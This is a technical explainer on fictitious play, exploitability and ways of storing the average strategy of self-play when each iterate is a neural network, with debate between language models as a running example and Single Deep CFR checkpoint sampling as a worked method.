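# Storing the average strategy of self-play when each policy is a large neural network

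## What fictitious play averages and why the average is needed

Fictitious play is a procedure for learning a two-player game by repetition. In every round, each player picks the strategy that does best against the average of everything the opponent has played so far. George W. Brown proposed it in 1951 as a way of computing solutions to games. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the players' average strategies approach a solution in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The proof does not cover the strategy a player picks in the latest round, which can stay poor however long play continues.

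In a small game, the average strategy is easy to store in a table. Storing it becomes an engineering problem when each round's strategy is a neural network, and takes substantial resources when that network is a language model. The language-model case arises in proposals to train AI systems by having two copies of a model debate each other in front of a judge.

### Zero-sum games and exploitability

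Write $u(p,q)$ for the expected payoff to the first player when she plays strategy $p$ and her opponent plays $q$. The opponent receives $-u(p,q)$. Strategies may be random: "rock half the time, paper half the time" is a strategy. A best response to $q$ is a strategy that earns the most against it:

$$\mathrm{BR}(q)=\arg\max_{p}\,u(p,q)$$

A Nash equilibrium is a pair $(p^*,q^*)$ in which each strategy is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by switching alone:

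$$u(p,q^*)\;\le\;u(p^*,q^*)\;\le\;u(p^*,q)\qquad\text{for all } p,q$$

Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Most pairs of strategies are not equilibria, and exploitability measures how far off they are:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(p,q)=\max_{p'}u(p',q)-\min_{q'}u(p,q')$$

Exploitability is the amount the first player could gain by switching to a best response, plus the same amount for the second player. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If both players always choose rock and a win is worth 1, either could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 2. Theorists also call it the duality gap, and some papers halve it, which matters when comparing their numbers.

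### The procedure by hand

Call the strategy that a player has in round $t$ her iterate, $p_t$. Fictitious play keeps the plain average of the iterates and responds to the opponent's average:

$$\bar p_t=\frac1t\sum_{s=1}^{t}p_s,\qquad p_{t+1}\in\mathrm{BR}(\bar q_t)$$

The opponent does the same with the roles reversed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the play is "fictitious" because each player acts as if the opponent had a fixed strategy, although the opponent is adapting too. In Brown's version, players update their beliefs in a different order than in the modern one. Berger drew attention back to this difference in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*. Robinson's proof covers both simultaneous and alternating updates.

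Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, both starting with rock and breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. Because the game is symmetric, they make the same choice every round, and one record of past moves serves for both. After round 1 the record is all rock, so the best response is paper. After round 3 it holds one rock and two papers. Against that record, paper would have scored 1 in total (one win, two draws) and scissors also 1 (two wins, one loss), so the players choose paper again under the tie rule. After this third paper, scissors becomes the best response.

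| Round | Choice | Rock / paper / scissors so far | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2.00 |
| 2 | paper | 1 / 1 / 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | paper | 1 / 2 / 0 | 0.67 |
| 4 | paper | 1 / 3 / 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | scissors | 1 / 3 / 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 | scissors | 1 / 3 / 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | scissors | 1 / 3 / 3 | 0.57 |
| 8 | scissors | 1 / 3 / 4 | 0.50 |
| 9 | scissors | 1 / 3 / 5 | 0.44 |
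| 10 | rock | 2 / 3 / 5 | 0.40 |

Ten rounds are too few to bring the shares near a third, partly because of the tie rule. If ties went to the move not just played, the counts after ten rounds would be 4, 3 and 3. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact pattern for later rounds. The runs last 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 rounds and so on, always in the order rock, paper, scissors. After 900 rounds the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the exploitability of the average is 0.044. After 90,000 rounds the counts are 29,800, 30,000 and 30,200, and the exploitability is 0.0044.

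The latest choice, meanwhile, gets no better. The run of scissors that ends in round 900 lasts 59 rounds, and an opponent who played rock throughout it would win every game. Each iterate is a single move, so the pair of current iterates has exploitability 2 in round 900, the same as in round 1. The cycling slows as training goes on, so someone who looked only at recent rounds might think the players had settled.

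### What the convergence theorem covers

Robinson proved that the payoff the first player's average guarantees against any opponent approaches the value of the game, and so does the highest payoff an opponent can earn against the second player's average. Exploitability is zero when these two payoffs are equal. The result implies nothing about $p_t$ itself.

The average does better than its parts because expected payoff is linear in each player's strategy. A challenger who meets the average with one fixed strategy earns exactly the mean of what that strategy would have earned against all the past iterates. Always playing rock wins through the scissors rounds and loses through the paper rounds, and over the whole record the two nearly cancel. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, give this in a form that holds for any pair of learning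 procedures in a zero-sum game:

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\bar p_T,\bar q_T)=\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_1(T)+\mathrm{Reg}_2(T)}{T}$$

Here a player's regret, $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, is how much more she would have earned over $T$ rounds by playing the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players' regrets grow more slowly than $T$, the average approaches equilibrium. The equation does not bound the exploitability of the last iterate, and the last iterates of many standard learning methods cycle or behave chaotically while their averages converge. Fictitious play does not guarantee low regret against an arbitrary opponent, so proving that its average converges requires Robinson's separate argument.

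Her argument gives only a very slow rate. For a game with $m$ moves for one player and $n$ for the other, the bound on exploitability after $t$ rounds shrinks like $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. With ten moves each, that is $t^{-1/18}$, and halving the bound takes about 260,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$. Rock-paper-scissors does show this rate, with exploitability falling to a tenth after a hundred times as many rounds. Wang refuted the conjecture with a ten-move game in which exploitability falls only like $t^{-1/3}$, even though no ties occur after the first round. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) built, for every whole number $k\ge 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ moves in which exploitability falls like $t^{-1/k}$. For $k=4$, the game has 20 moves, and reducing exploitability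 to a tenth takes ten thousand times as many rounds.

These games were designed to be hard, and it is still an open question which features of a game guarantee the faster rate. But they show that the number of iterates in the average can be very large, which matters if each iterate is a network that has to be stored.

The theorem also assumes exact best responses, which no one can compute for a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). David Leslie and Edmund Collins relaxed this assumption in 2006 with "weakened" fictitious play. Its responses need only become increasingly good, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) puts it, and it also tolerates errors in updating the average if they fade. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, cite this tolerance as the reason the method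 suits machine learning. An imperfect stored copy of the average therefore does no lasting harm if its error shrinks as training proceeds, but the tolerance doesn't cover errors that persist.

### The average as opponent and as result

Fictitious play uses the average strategy as the opponent during training and as the final result. In round $t+1$, each player has to find a good reply to $\bar q_t$, so an up-to-date average must be available in every round. After training, the average is the strategy to use because it is the one the theorem covers.

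The average strategy has different requirements as a training opponent and as the final result. To find a best response, a learner only has to play against the average, so the opponent's moves can come from one network or from a thousand saved networks used in turn. The final result only has to be produced once, but it must run wherever people will use it, often as a single network on limited hardware.

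Low-regret learning methods typically have each player react to the opponent's current strategy and need the average only once training is over. *Model-Free Online Learning in Unknown Sequential Decision Making Problems and Games* (2021) adds a separate bookkeeping phase to its algorithm to obtain that average. The average can instead be used only during training. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme in which a new policy trains against opponents sampled from a population of earlier ones. If a developer does this and then releases only the newest policy, that policy has trained against the average, but Robinson's theorem gives no assurance about it.

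### Debate as a zero-sum game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the transcript and decides who won, and each agent tries to maximise its probability of winning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) formalises debate as a separate game for each input. The first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the second player's is one minus that. The payoffs add up to one, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives. A model that debates many questions plays all these games at once, or equivalently one large game that starts with a randomly drawn question.

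The strategies in this game are language models. A language model takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In a debate the text is the question and the transcript so far. Game theorists would call this the player's information state, meaning everything it knows when it must act. The probability of a whole speech $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ in information state $x$ is the product over its tokens:

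$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

The model defines a probability for every speech in every situation, so it is a strategy. The judge's verdict determines the payoff. For example, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used a judge model's confidence in a debater's side as the reward in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium of the debate game both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can, but they saw that training might not reach one. Agents could learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose when an opponent's play fluctuates toward dishonesty. This is the same kind of cycle as in rock-paper-scissors, and training against a mix of old and new debaters would keep exposing agents to dishonest tricks.

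It is less clear that good debating requires randomness. If the debaters strictly alternate and both see everything, the game has perfect information, like chess, and some equilibrium exists in which neither side randomises. Irving and colleagues gave two reasons not to rely on this. In some versions of debate, both agents speak at the same time, and a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one with hidden information. Even with a non-random equilibrium, Robinson's theorem would still cover only the average strategy, not the last iterate.

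Convergence also doesn't make the winning answer true. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes earlier work that treats debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs. In these models, time-averaged play reaches an equilibrium by classic results, but the paper observes that they assume the equilibrium answer is correct. Averaging can help training reach an equilibrium, but whether honest debaters win there depends on the judge and the rules.

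### Why a table can hold the average and a network cannot

For rock-paper-scissors the whole average is three numbers, and each new iterate changes them by a simple rule:

$$\bar p_t=\bar p_{t-1}+\tfrac1t\,(p_t-\bar p_{t-1})$$

The algorithm can then discard the old iterates, so memory does not grow with the number of rounds, and the stored average is exact. A game with several moves works the same way, but it needs one such list for every information state, with each iterate weighted by how likely the player was to reach that state.

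Debate has far too many information states for this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible speeches of 100 tokens. A network can handle any of them because it computes its probabilities from the text using a fixed number of parameters. But its output is not linear in those parameters, so averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their strategies. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if both are −1. Averaging the two sets of weights makes both weights 0, so the resulting network returns zero for every input. Each round of training also changes the parameters that encoded the previous iterate, so the old strategy is lost unless someone has saved a copy.

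There are three ways to store the average strategy. A checkpoint mixture is a stored set of past networks, one of which is drawn at random for each game. *Generalization in Mean Field Games by Learning Master Policies* (2021) returns its average this way, as a uniform distribution over past policies. A reservoir buffer stores a fixed-size sample of past moves rather than past networks, and every move recorded so far has the same chance of being in the sample. An average-policy network is an additional network trained by supervised learning to imitate the average strategy. Heinrich and Silver train theirs on the contents of a reservoir buffer.

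## How to average strategies in a game with several moves

Rock-paper-scissors ends after one move, so averaging strategies only means averaging the probability of each of the three moves. In a longer game, a player can randomise in two ways, and averaging without accounting for the difference can produce a strategy that plays worse than any of the strategies averaged.

A player can randomise once, before the game starts, by drawing a complete plan that fixes a move for every information state she might face. Such a plan is a pure strategy, and a probability distribution over plans is a mixed strategy. Alternatively, she can use a behavioural strategy, which randomises at every move with a separate distribution for each information state. With ten information states and two moves in each, a mixed strategy needs a probability for each of the $2^{10}=1{,}024$ plans, while a behavioural strategy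 needs ten probabilities. For this reason, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, rewrote fictitious play in behavioural strategies, so that the work per round grows linearly with the size of the game instead of exponentially.

A language model is a behavioural strategy because it randomises at every token. The average strategy in fictitious play is a mixed strategy, in which the player picks a past iterate at random before the game and uses it throughout. A single network that stores the average must therefore be a behavioural strategy that plays exactly like this mixed strategy.

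### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and vice versa. Perfect recall means that a player never forgets anything she knew or did earlier in the game. Two strategies are equivalent if they give every course of play the same probability, whatever the opponents do. They therefore earn the same expected payoff against every opponent, so Robinson's guarantee for the average mixed strategy also holds for the equivalent behavioural strategy.

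Kuhn also proved a converse, which most textbooks omit, as Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*. If a game lacks perfect recall, so that a player can forget, at least one mixed strategy has no behavioural equivalent.

A debater that reads the question and the whole transcript before every speech, including its own earlier speeches, has perfect recall.

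### Weighting each iterate by its reach probability

Call the iterates $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ and let $x$ be an information state. The reach probability $\rho_t(x)$ is the product of the probabilities that iterate $t$ gives to the player's own moves on the way to $x$:

$$\rho_t(x)=\prod_{(x',a')\,\text{before}\,x}\pi_t(a'\mid x')$$

If the mixture picks iterate $t$ with probability $w_t$, the equivalent behavioural strategy is

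$$\bar\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{t}w_t\,\rho_t(x)\,\pi_t(a\mid x)}{\sum_{t}w_t\,\rho_t(x)}$$

The denominator is the probability that the mixture makes all the moves that lead to $x$. The numerator is the probability that it makes those moves and then chooses $a$. Their ratio is the probability that the mixture chooses $a$ once the game has reached $x$. The probabilities of the opponent's moves and of chance events don't appear because they multiply every term by the same factor and cancel.

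Sakos (2025) proves Kuhn's theorem with this ratio in *Lecture 13*. Perfect recall ensures that only one sequence of the player's own moves leads to each information state, so the reach probability has a single value there. When we multiply the ratios for the player's moves along a course of play, each denominator cancels the numerator before it, leaving the probability that the mixture makes those moves. If no iterate reaches $x$, the denominator is zero and any distribution can be used there.

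In plain fictitious play, every $w_t$ is $1/T$. Other algorithms use the same formula with different weights. For example, the "linear" variant of counterfactual regret minimisation, a family of methods for solving poker-like games, weights iterate $t$ in proportion to $t$. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Steinberger, 2019) reports that this variant converges up to a hundred times faster in some large games.

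The running update for a table also changes. For a one-move game, the new iterate moved the average by a step of $1/t$. In a longer game the step depends on the information state:

$$\alpha_t(x)=\frac{\rho_t(x)}{(t-1)\,\bar\rho_{t-1}(x)+\rho_t(x)}$$

Here $\bar\rho_{t-1}(x)$ is the reach probability of the average so far. If the new iterate never reaches $x$, the step is zero and its action probabilities there don't affect the average. If only the new iterate reaches $x$, the step is one and its action probabilities replace the old entry.

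Heinrich and colleagues measured how much this matters in Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with six cards and two betting rounds. They compared the reach-weighted step with an older rule from Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, which uses the same step of $1/(t+1)$ in every information state. The older rule had no convergence guarantee for games with hidden information. Both versions stored the strategies in exact tables and computed exact best responses. Over five runs of 400,000 rounds each, exploitability under the older rule was noisy, while every run with the reach-weighted step ended much closer to equilibrium.

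### A worked example with two debaters

Suppose training has produced two iterates, debaters A and B. A opens with a strong claim 90% of the time, and B does so 10% of the time. After either a strong or a mild opening, A always quotes evidence and B never does. The average strategy picks one of them with equal chance and lets it play the whole debate.

Half of all debates then start with a strong claim, and A is responsible for nine out of ten of these. The chance of a quotation after a strong opening is

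$$\frac{0.5\times0.9\times1+0.5\times0.1\times0}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9$$

Averaging move by move ignores the opening and takes the mean of A's 1 and B's 0, which is 0.5. This changes how often each kind of debate occurs.

| Course of the debate | A alone | B alone | Equal mixture | Move-by-move average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong claim, quotation | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| strong claim, no quotation | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
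| mild claim, quotation | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| mild claim, no quotation | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In both averages, half of the openings are strong and half of the debates contain a quotation. Checking these two rates separately would therefore not reveal that the move-by-move average has lost the connection between the strength of the opening and the use of a quotation.

This can lose games. Suppose the judge decides against any debater who makes a strong claim without a quotation, and calls everything else a draw. A never loses and B loses 10% of the time, so the mixture loses 5%, the mean of the two. The move-by-move average loses 25%, more than either debater alone. The convergence results rely on the argument that the average's payoff is the mean of the iterates' payoffs, and that argument does not apply to the move-by-move average.

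### The same formula for tokens

A language model makes one move per token, so the formula also applies inside a single speech. Let $h$ be the text before the next token: the question, the transcript and the unfinished speech. Collecting the weights into one term gives

$$P(t\mid h)=\frac{w_t\,\rho_t(h)}{\sum_s w_s\,\rho_s(h)},\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid h)=\sum_t P(t\mid h)\,\pi_t(y\mid h)$$

This is Bayes' rule. Before the debate, each iterate has probability $w_t$ of being the one playing. Every token the debater writes is evidence about which iterate is writing, and $P(t\mid h)$ is the posterior probability that iterate $t$ is the author given the text so far. In the example, the strong opening raises the probability that A is the author from 0.5 to 0.9, which also raises the chance of a quotation. Statisticians call this kind of prediction Bayesian model averaging. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding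 of Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the same two operations, updating the weights and then averaging the predictions, to interpret attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text.

Researchers have built language models along these lines for a different purpose. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a model that has separate experts for domains such as medicine or news, and that uses Bayes' rule at each step to infer which domain the text belongs to. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to experts that are complete language models. They had to estimate each domain's prior probability from sample text, whereas in fictitious play the prior is the known mixture weight $w_t$.

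Debate also requires replacing the probability of all the text so far, which the domain posterior uses, with a reach probability, which counts only the tokens that the player wrote. An iterate assigns probabilities to the opponent's words too, but multiplying these in would raise the weight of iterates that happen to predict the opponent well.

Over a long speech, the posterior usually concentrates on one iterate. Suppose A and B start with equal weight, the speech is sampled from A, and A typically gives each token 5% more probability than B does. After 200 tokens the odds in favour of A are $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000 to one. If the difference is 1%, the odds are about 7 to one after 200 tokens and 21,000 to one after 1,000. Once the odds are this high, the average strategy chooses tokens with almost the same probabilities as A. Its randomness lies mostly in the early tokens, which determine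 which iterate the rest of the speech follows.

Li and colleagues found this with domain experts, where the posterior was close to zero for most experts even as they added more. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) reports that two or four experts per token were enough, and that the weights could stay fixed for the second half of a document with no loss. Its weights came from the similarity of the text to each expert's training data, not from Bayes' rule. Legal text and program code are also much easier to distinguish than two checkpoints saved a day apart. When two iterates assign similar probabilities to the text so far, the posterior should stay split between them, and it does, because they may still differ later in the debate.

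A single network that represents the average has to infer the author from the text in the same way, because it has no separate record of which iterate it is imitating. After a strong opening, its next-token probabilities have to reflect that A probably wrote it. Heinrich and Silver get training data with the right proportions by sampling whole games from each past iterate according to its weight. Strong openings in this data come mostly from A, and quotations follow them 90% of the time, so there is no need to compute reach probabilities. The proportions are correct only if all the iterates face the same opponents, because otherwise the probabilities of the opponents' moves don't cancel.

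The inference may depend on small cues. If two checkpoints differ in their phrasing at the start of a debate and in how often they concede a point at the end, the network must use the early phrasing to predict whether the checkpoint will concede. A network that doesn't do this can still predict most tokens well, but its prediction at the concession will be close to the move-by-move average.

### Averaging the probabilities of each token

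The move-by-move average is tempting for language models because it is easy to compute: run every iterate on the same text and take the mean of their next-token probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, write the difference as a change in the order of two operations. For a speech of $n$ tokens and $T$ equally weighted iterates,

$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t}\prod_{k=1}^{n}\pi_t(y_k\mid h_k)}_{\text{the mixture}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac1T\sum_{t}\pi_t(y_k\mid h_k)}_{\text{per-token average}}$$

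The mixture picks one iterate at random to write the whole speech, while the per-token average in effect picks an iterate again for every token. Suppose two iterates differ at ten points in a speech, and each always uses its own wording. The mixture produces each iterate's speech half the time. The per-token average produces $2^{10}=1{,}024$ different speeches, and 1,022 of them are hybrids that neither iterate would write.

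Malinin and Gales tested both the per-token average and the mixture on ensembles of ten translation models and six speech-recognition models, and the per-token average did slightly better. Its word error rate on clean speech was 4.2%, against 4.5% for the mixture, and it scored marginally higher in translation. They suggest this is because beam search, the usual way of finding a likely output, works token by token. But their models differed only in their random starting points, so their predictions were mostly similar. Successive iterates of fictitious play can differ sharply, with one playing rock and the next paper, because each one exploits the weaknesses of those before it. The tests also measured the quality of the outputs rather than how closely they matched the mixture.

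A developer can make this mistake without noticing. Malinin and Gales reported that Fairseq, a widely used software library for such models, combined ensembles by averaging their predictions at each token at the time.

### Averaging log-probabilities

Another shortcut is to average the logarithms of the probabilities and then rescale so that they sum to one. This gives a normalised geometric mean:

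$$\pi_{\text{geo}}(y\mid h)\;\propto\;\prod_t\pi_t(y\mid h)^{w_t}$$

A geometric mean is near zero if any of its factors is near zero, so this average favours moves to which every iterate gives a reasonable probability. Suppose one debater answers an objection with a quotation 90% of the time and a hedge 10% of the time, while another attacks the opponent's source 90% of the time and hedges 10% of the time. With equal weights, the mixture quotes 45% of the time, attacks 45% and hedges 10%. The geometric mean gives quoting and attacking probability zero, because one debater never attacks and the other never quotes, so after rescaling it hedges every time.

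This is close to the opposite of what fictitious play requires. The average has to keep playing the moves on which past iterates disagreed, so that an opponent who forgets the reply to one of them loses to it. If the iterates are pure and share no move, as with rock and paper, all the products are zero and the geometric mean does not exist. Language models rarely assign exact zeros, but very small probabilities have nearly the same effect.

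A geometric mixture can still be useful in an algorithm designed for it. Nash-MD, which trains language models without storing an average, uses one, but its guarantees don't come from Robinson's theorem.

### Averaging the network weights

Averaging the parameters of the past networks is the least demanding shortcut, since the result is one network of the usual size. But that network does not generally play the average strategy, as the toy network with two weights showed. The difference can be large. Li and colleagues trained eight domain experts and compared a network with the plain mean of their weights against an ensemble that combined their output probabilities using the domain posterior. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so lower is better. The weight average scored 47.4 and the ensemble 17.2 for experts with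 125 million parameters, and the scores were 18.0 and 13.0 with 1.3 billion. An ordinary single model trained with the same budget scored 19.9 and 14.2, better than the weight average at both sizes.

Li and colleagues closed most of the gap by weighting the experts unequally, according to each one's posterior probability for the target domain. The merged network then scored 18.0 and 13.4. This method requires knowing the domain in advance and building a separate network for each domain, but in the average strategy the weights change with every token.

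Shared training helps too. Averaging the weights of experts that had no common training before they split gave perplexities in the thousands, even though the experts started from identical random weights. Checkpoints from one self-play run share nearly all of their training, so their weight average would probably be a fluent debater, but it need not be the average strategy. A model computes its probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling raw scores called logits. If the networks are close enough that the logits change linearly with the weights, averaging the weights averages the logits, and the result is the geometric mean again. If they are further apart, the merged network's behavior has no simple description.

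### Forgotten turns and hidden reasoning

A long debate may not fit into a model's context window. If a developer drops or summarises the earliest turns, the debater no longer has perfect recall. *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Maschler, Solan and Zamir, 2013) gives examples of games in which some mixed strategies have no behavioural equivalent. The mixture of the two debaters has none either if the opening is lost before the decision to quote. A single network must then quote with the same probability $q$ after both kinds of opening, but matching the mixture would require $q=0.9$ after a strong claim and $q=0.1$ after a mild one. Training on samples from the mixture gives $q=0.5$, the move-by-move average, regardless of the size of the network or the amount of data.

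Keeping the opening in the context can fix this, but more training cannot. Drawing one checkpoint for the whole debate can also fix it, because the opening and the quotation then both depend on which checkpoint was drawn, even if the opening is not in the context.

Reasoning models add a different problem. They write private reasoning $z$ before the speech $y$, and the opponent and judge see only the speech. If the reasoning stays in the debater's own context, its tokens are ordinary moves and their probabilities enter the reach probability like any others. Developers often discard it after each turn to save space. The later information state then contains the speech but not the reasoning behind it, and the probability that iterate $t$ gave the speech is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it:

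$$\pi_t(y\mid x)=\sum_z\pi_t(z\mid x)\,\pi_t(y\mid x,z)$$

If each whole speech counts as one move, the debater still remembers all its moves, so an equivalent behavioural strategy exists. But its weights are hard to compute, because they require a sum over all the reasoning that could precede the speech. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible pieces of reasoning that are 1,000 tokens long. One could sample some reasoning from each iterate and average the resulting probabilities of the speech. But a given speech is very unlikely after most pieces of reasoning, so the estimate would depend on the few samples that happen to make it likely. Malinin and Gales call a similar sum over all possible translations of a sentence intractable, and note that plain sampling would need prohibitively many samples.

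Without hidden reasoning, the weights are straightforward to compute, though they take considerable computation. Steinberger computes them for poker by running every stored network on each decision that led to the current state, which typically takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. Saving the running products reduces this to one run per network at each new step. He also proves that an opponent cannot tell from play whether it faces this calculated average or a single stored network drawn for the whole game. Drawing a network requires no reach probabilities, so it works equally well when hidden reasoning makes them impossible to compute.

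## Keeping past checkpoints and drawing one for each game

Steinberger's Single Deep CFR algorithm stores the average strategy for poker as a checkpoint mixture. For each move in each information state, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that move there, weighted by how likely chance and the opponent are to lead to that state. In each iteration, the player chooses moves in proportion to their positive totals. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of these strategies approaches equilibrium, but the latest one usually does not.

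### How Single Deep CFR works

Large games have too many information states for a table of totals. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, therefore trained a neural network to predict regrets from the cards and the bets. Single Deep CFR trains its networks in the same way but stores the average differently. The players take turns to update, and one player's update goes as follows:

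1. She plays through parts of the game many times against the opponent's current strategy. At her own decisions she tries every move, and at the opponent's decisions and chance events she samples one. This gives estimates of the regret for each move, which she adds to a memory of earlier estimates.
2. She trains a network on this memory to predict the regret for each move in any information state.
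3. She saves the network together with its iteration number $t$.

Each saved network defines a strategy. If it predicts a regret of 3 for raising, 1 for calling and −2 for folding, the player raises 75% of the time, calls 25% of the time and never folds. If no regret is positive, the player chooses the move with the highest regret.

To play the average strategy after $T$ iterations, she draws a saved network with probability proportional to its iteration number:

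$$w_t=\frac{2t}{T(T+1)}$$

After 300 iterations, the newest network has a 0.66% chance of being drawn and the oldest a 0.002% chance. The player uses the same network for the whole game and draws again before the next one. Each decision requires running one network once, however many are stored. The original Deep CFR instead trains another network to imitate the average, but Steinberger found that drawing a saved network did better in poker.

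### Why the draw reproduces the average exactly

Drawing one network for each game gives every iterate the right weight in every information state, without calculating any reach probabilities. The player draws network $t$ with probability $w_t$, and that network's moves lead to information state $x$ with probability $\rho_t(x)$. Among the games that reach $x$, the share played by network $t$ is therefore proportional to $w_t\,\rho_t(x)$, which is its weight in the average strategy.

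Steinberger proves in Theorem 2 that if every saved network predicts its regrets perfectly, Single Deep CFR plays the average strategy of linear CFR without error. Real networks make errors, which make the individual iterates worse. But drawing from the networks still gives the exact average of the strategies they play, so storing the average this way adds no further error. The argument does not depend on how training produced the iterates, so it also applies to the best responses of fictitious play.

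Small changes to the procedure can break this equivalence. Drawing a new network for each turn gives the move-by-move average instead. Keeping the same network for several games lets an opponent work out from the early games which network it faces and then exploit that network rather than the average.

The same problem arises in training if the learner is told which opponent it is facing. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, avoided it when they trained agents for two simple video games. The part of their network that chooses moves receives the probability of meeting each past opponent, but not the identity of the one drawn. If it received the identity, the agent would learn a separate reply to each past strategy instead of a single reply to their average. The part that estimates expected payoffs during training does receive the identity, because this may make its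 estimates less noisy.

### When the full distribution is needed

Drawing one network is enough to choose a move, but not to calculate the probability of every possible move under the average strategy. That calculation still requires running every stored network. *DREAM* (Steinberger, Lerer and Brown, 2020) reports the same requirement for a later poker algorithm that also stores its average this way.

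The calculation can omit a checkpoint once it gives probability zero to a move the player has already made. Language models rarely give exact zeros, but a developer could skip checkpoints whose posterior probability has become negligible, with little error. A language model can score a finished text in one pass, so finding how likely the average strategy was to produce a given speech takes one pass per checkpoint. Generating a new speech from the full distribution would require running all the remaining checkpoints for every token.

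Many uses of the average strategy need only moves sampled from it, including training against drawn checkpoints, measuring win rates and estimating exploitability. In a poker game too large for an exact calculation, Steinberger and colleagues froze one player's strategy, trained a separate agent to beat it, and had the two play a million hands. The agent's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a better reply may exist. Each measurement took 12 hours on six processors. The full distribution over moves is useful mainly for calculating exploitability exactly in a small game, or for training another network to match the average's probabilities.

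### Separate draws for the two sides

If both sides play their average strategies, each needs its own draw. The convergence guarantee is for the pair $(\bar p_T,\bar q_T)$, in which the two players randomise independently. The expected payoff of this pair covers every combination of past strategies:

$$u(\bar p_T,\bar q_T)=\sum_{s=1}^{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_s\,w_t\,u(p_s,q_t)$$

If both sides instead use checkpoints from the same round, the expected payoff is $\sum_t w_t\,u(p_t,q_t)$. This sum leaves out every pairing of strategies from different rounds.

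In the rock-paper-scissors example, the two players' moves matched in every round, so pairing strategies from the same round always gives a tie. After ten rounds, each player's record holds two rocks, three papers and five scissors. If each player's move is instead picked independently from their own record, 38% of games are ties.

Matched checkpoints can be misleading in debate as well. Suppose that in one round of training, the first speaker opens with statistics and the second learns to challenge their source. In the next round, the first speaker opens with an anecdote and the second learns to give a counterexample. If both sides use the same round's checkpoint, every opening gets the reply that suits it. With separate draws, half the openings of each kind get the reply learned for the other. Games between matched checkpoints make the second speaker's average strategy look better than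 it is. They are also poor training data for an average-policy network, which would learn to match its reply to the opening, unlike the average strategy.

This mistake is easy to make when one model plays both sides. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, two agents share a language model and differ only in the prompts that describe their roles. If a developer saved checkpoints of such a model and loaded one for each debate, both sides would always come from the same round. Drawing a checkpoint separately for each side fixes this. With 100 equally likely checkpoints, the two draws match in 1% of debates, and there is no reason to exclude them.

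### Storage for poker networks and language models

The poker network of Brown and colleagues has 98,948 parameters, although one of the games they tested it on has over a billion information states. At four bytes per parameter, the network takes less than 400 KB. Steinberger calculates that 25,000 networks of this size would need 10 GB of disk space, and Deep CFR usually trains for only a few hundred iterations. In his experiments on a poker game with five shared cards, the saved networks together took 120 MB. Deep CFR's alternative, which records a sample of past strategies and trains a network on it, needed about 25 GB of memory for each strategy buffer. The saved networks can also stay on disk until the player draws them.

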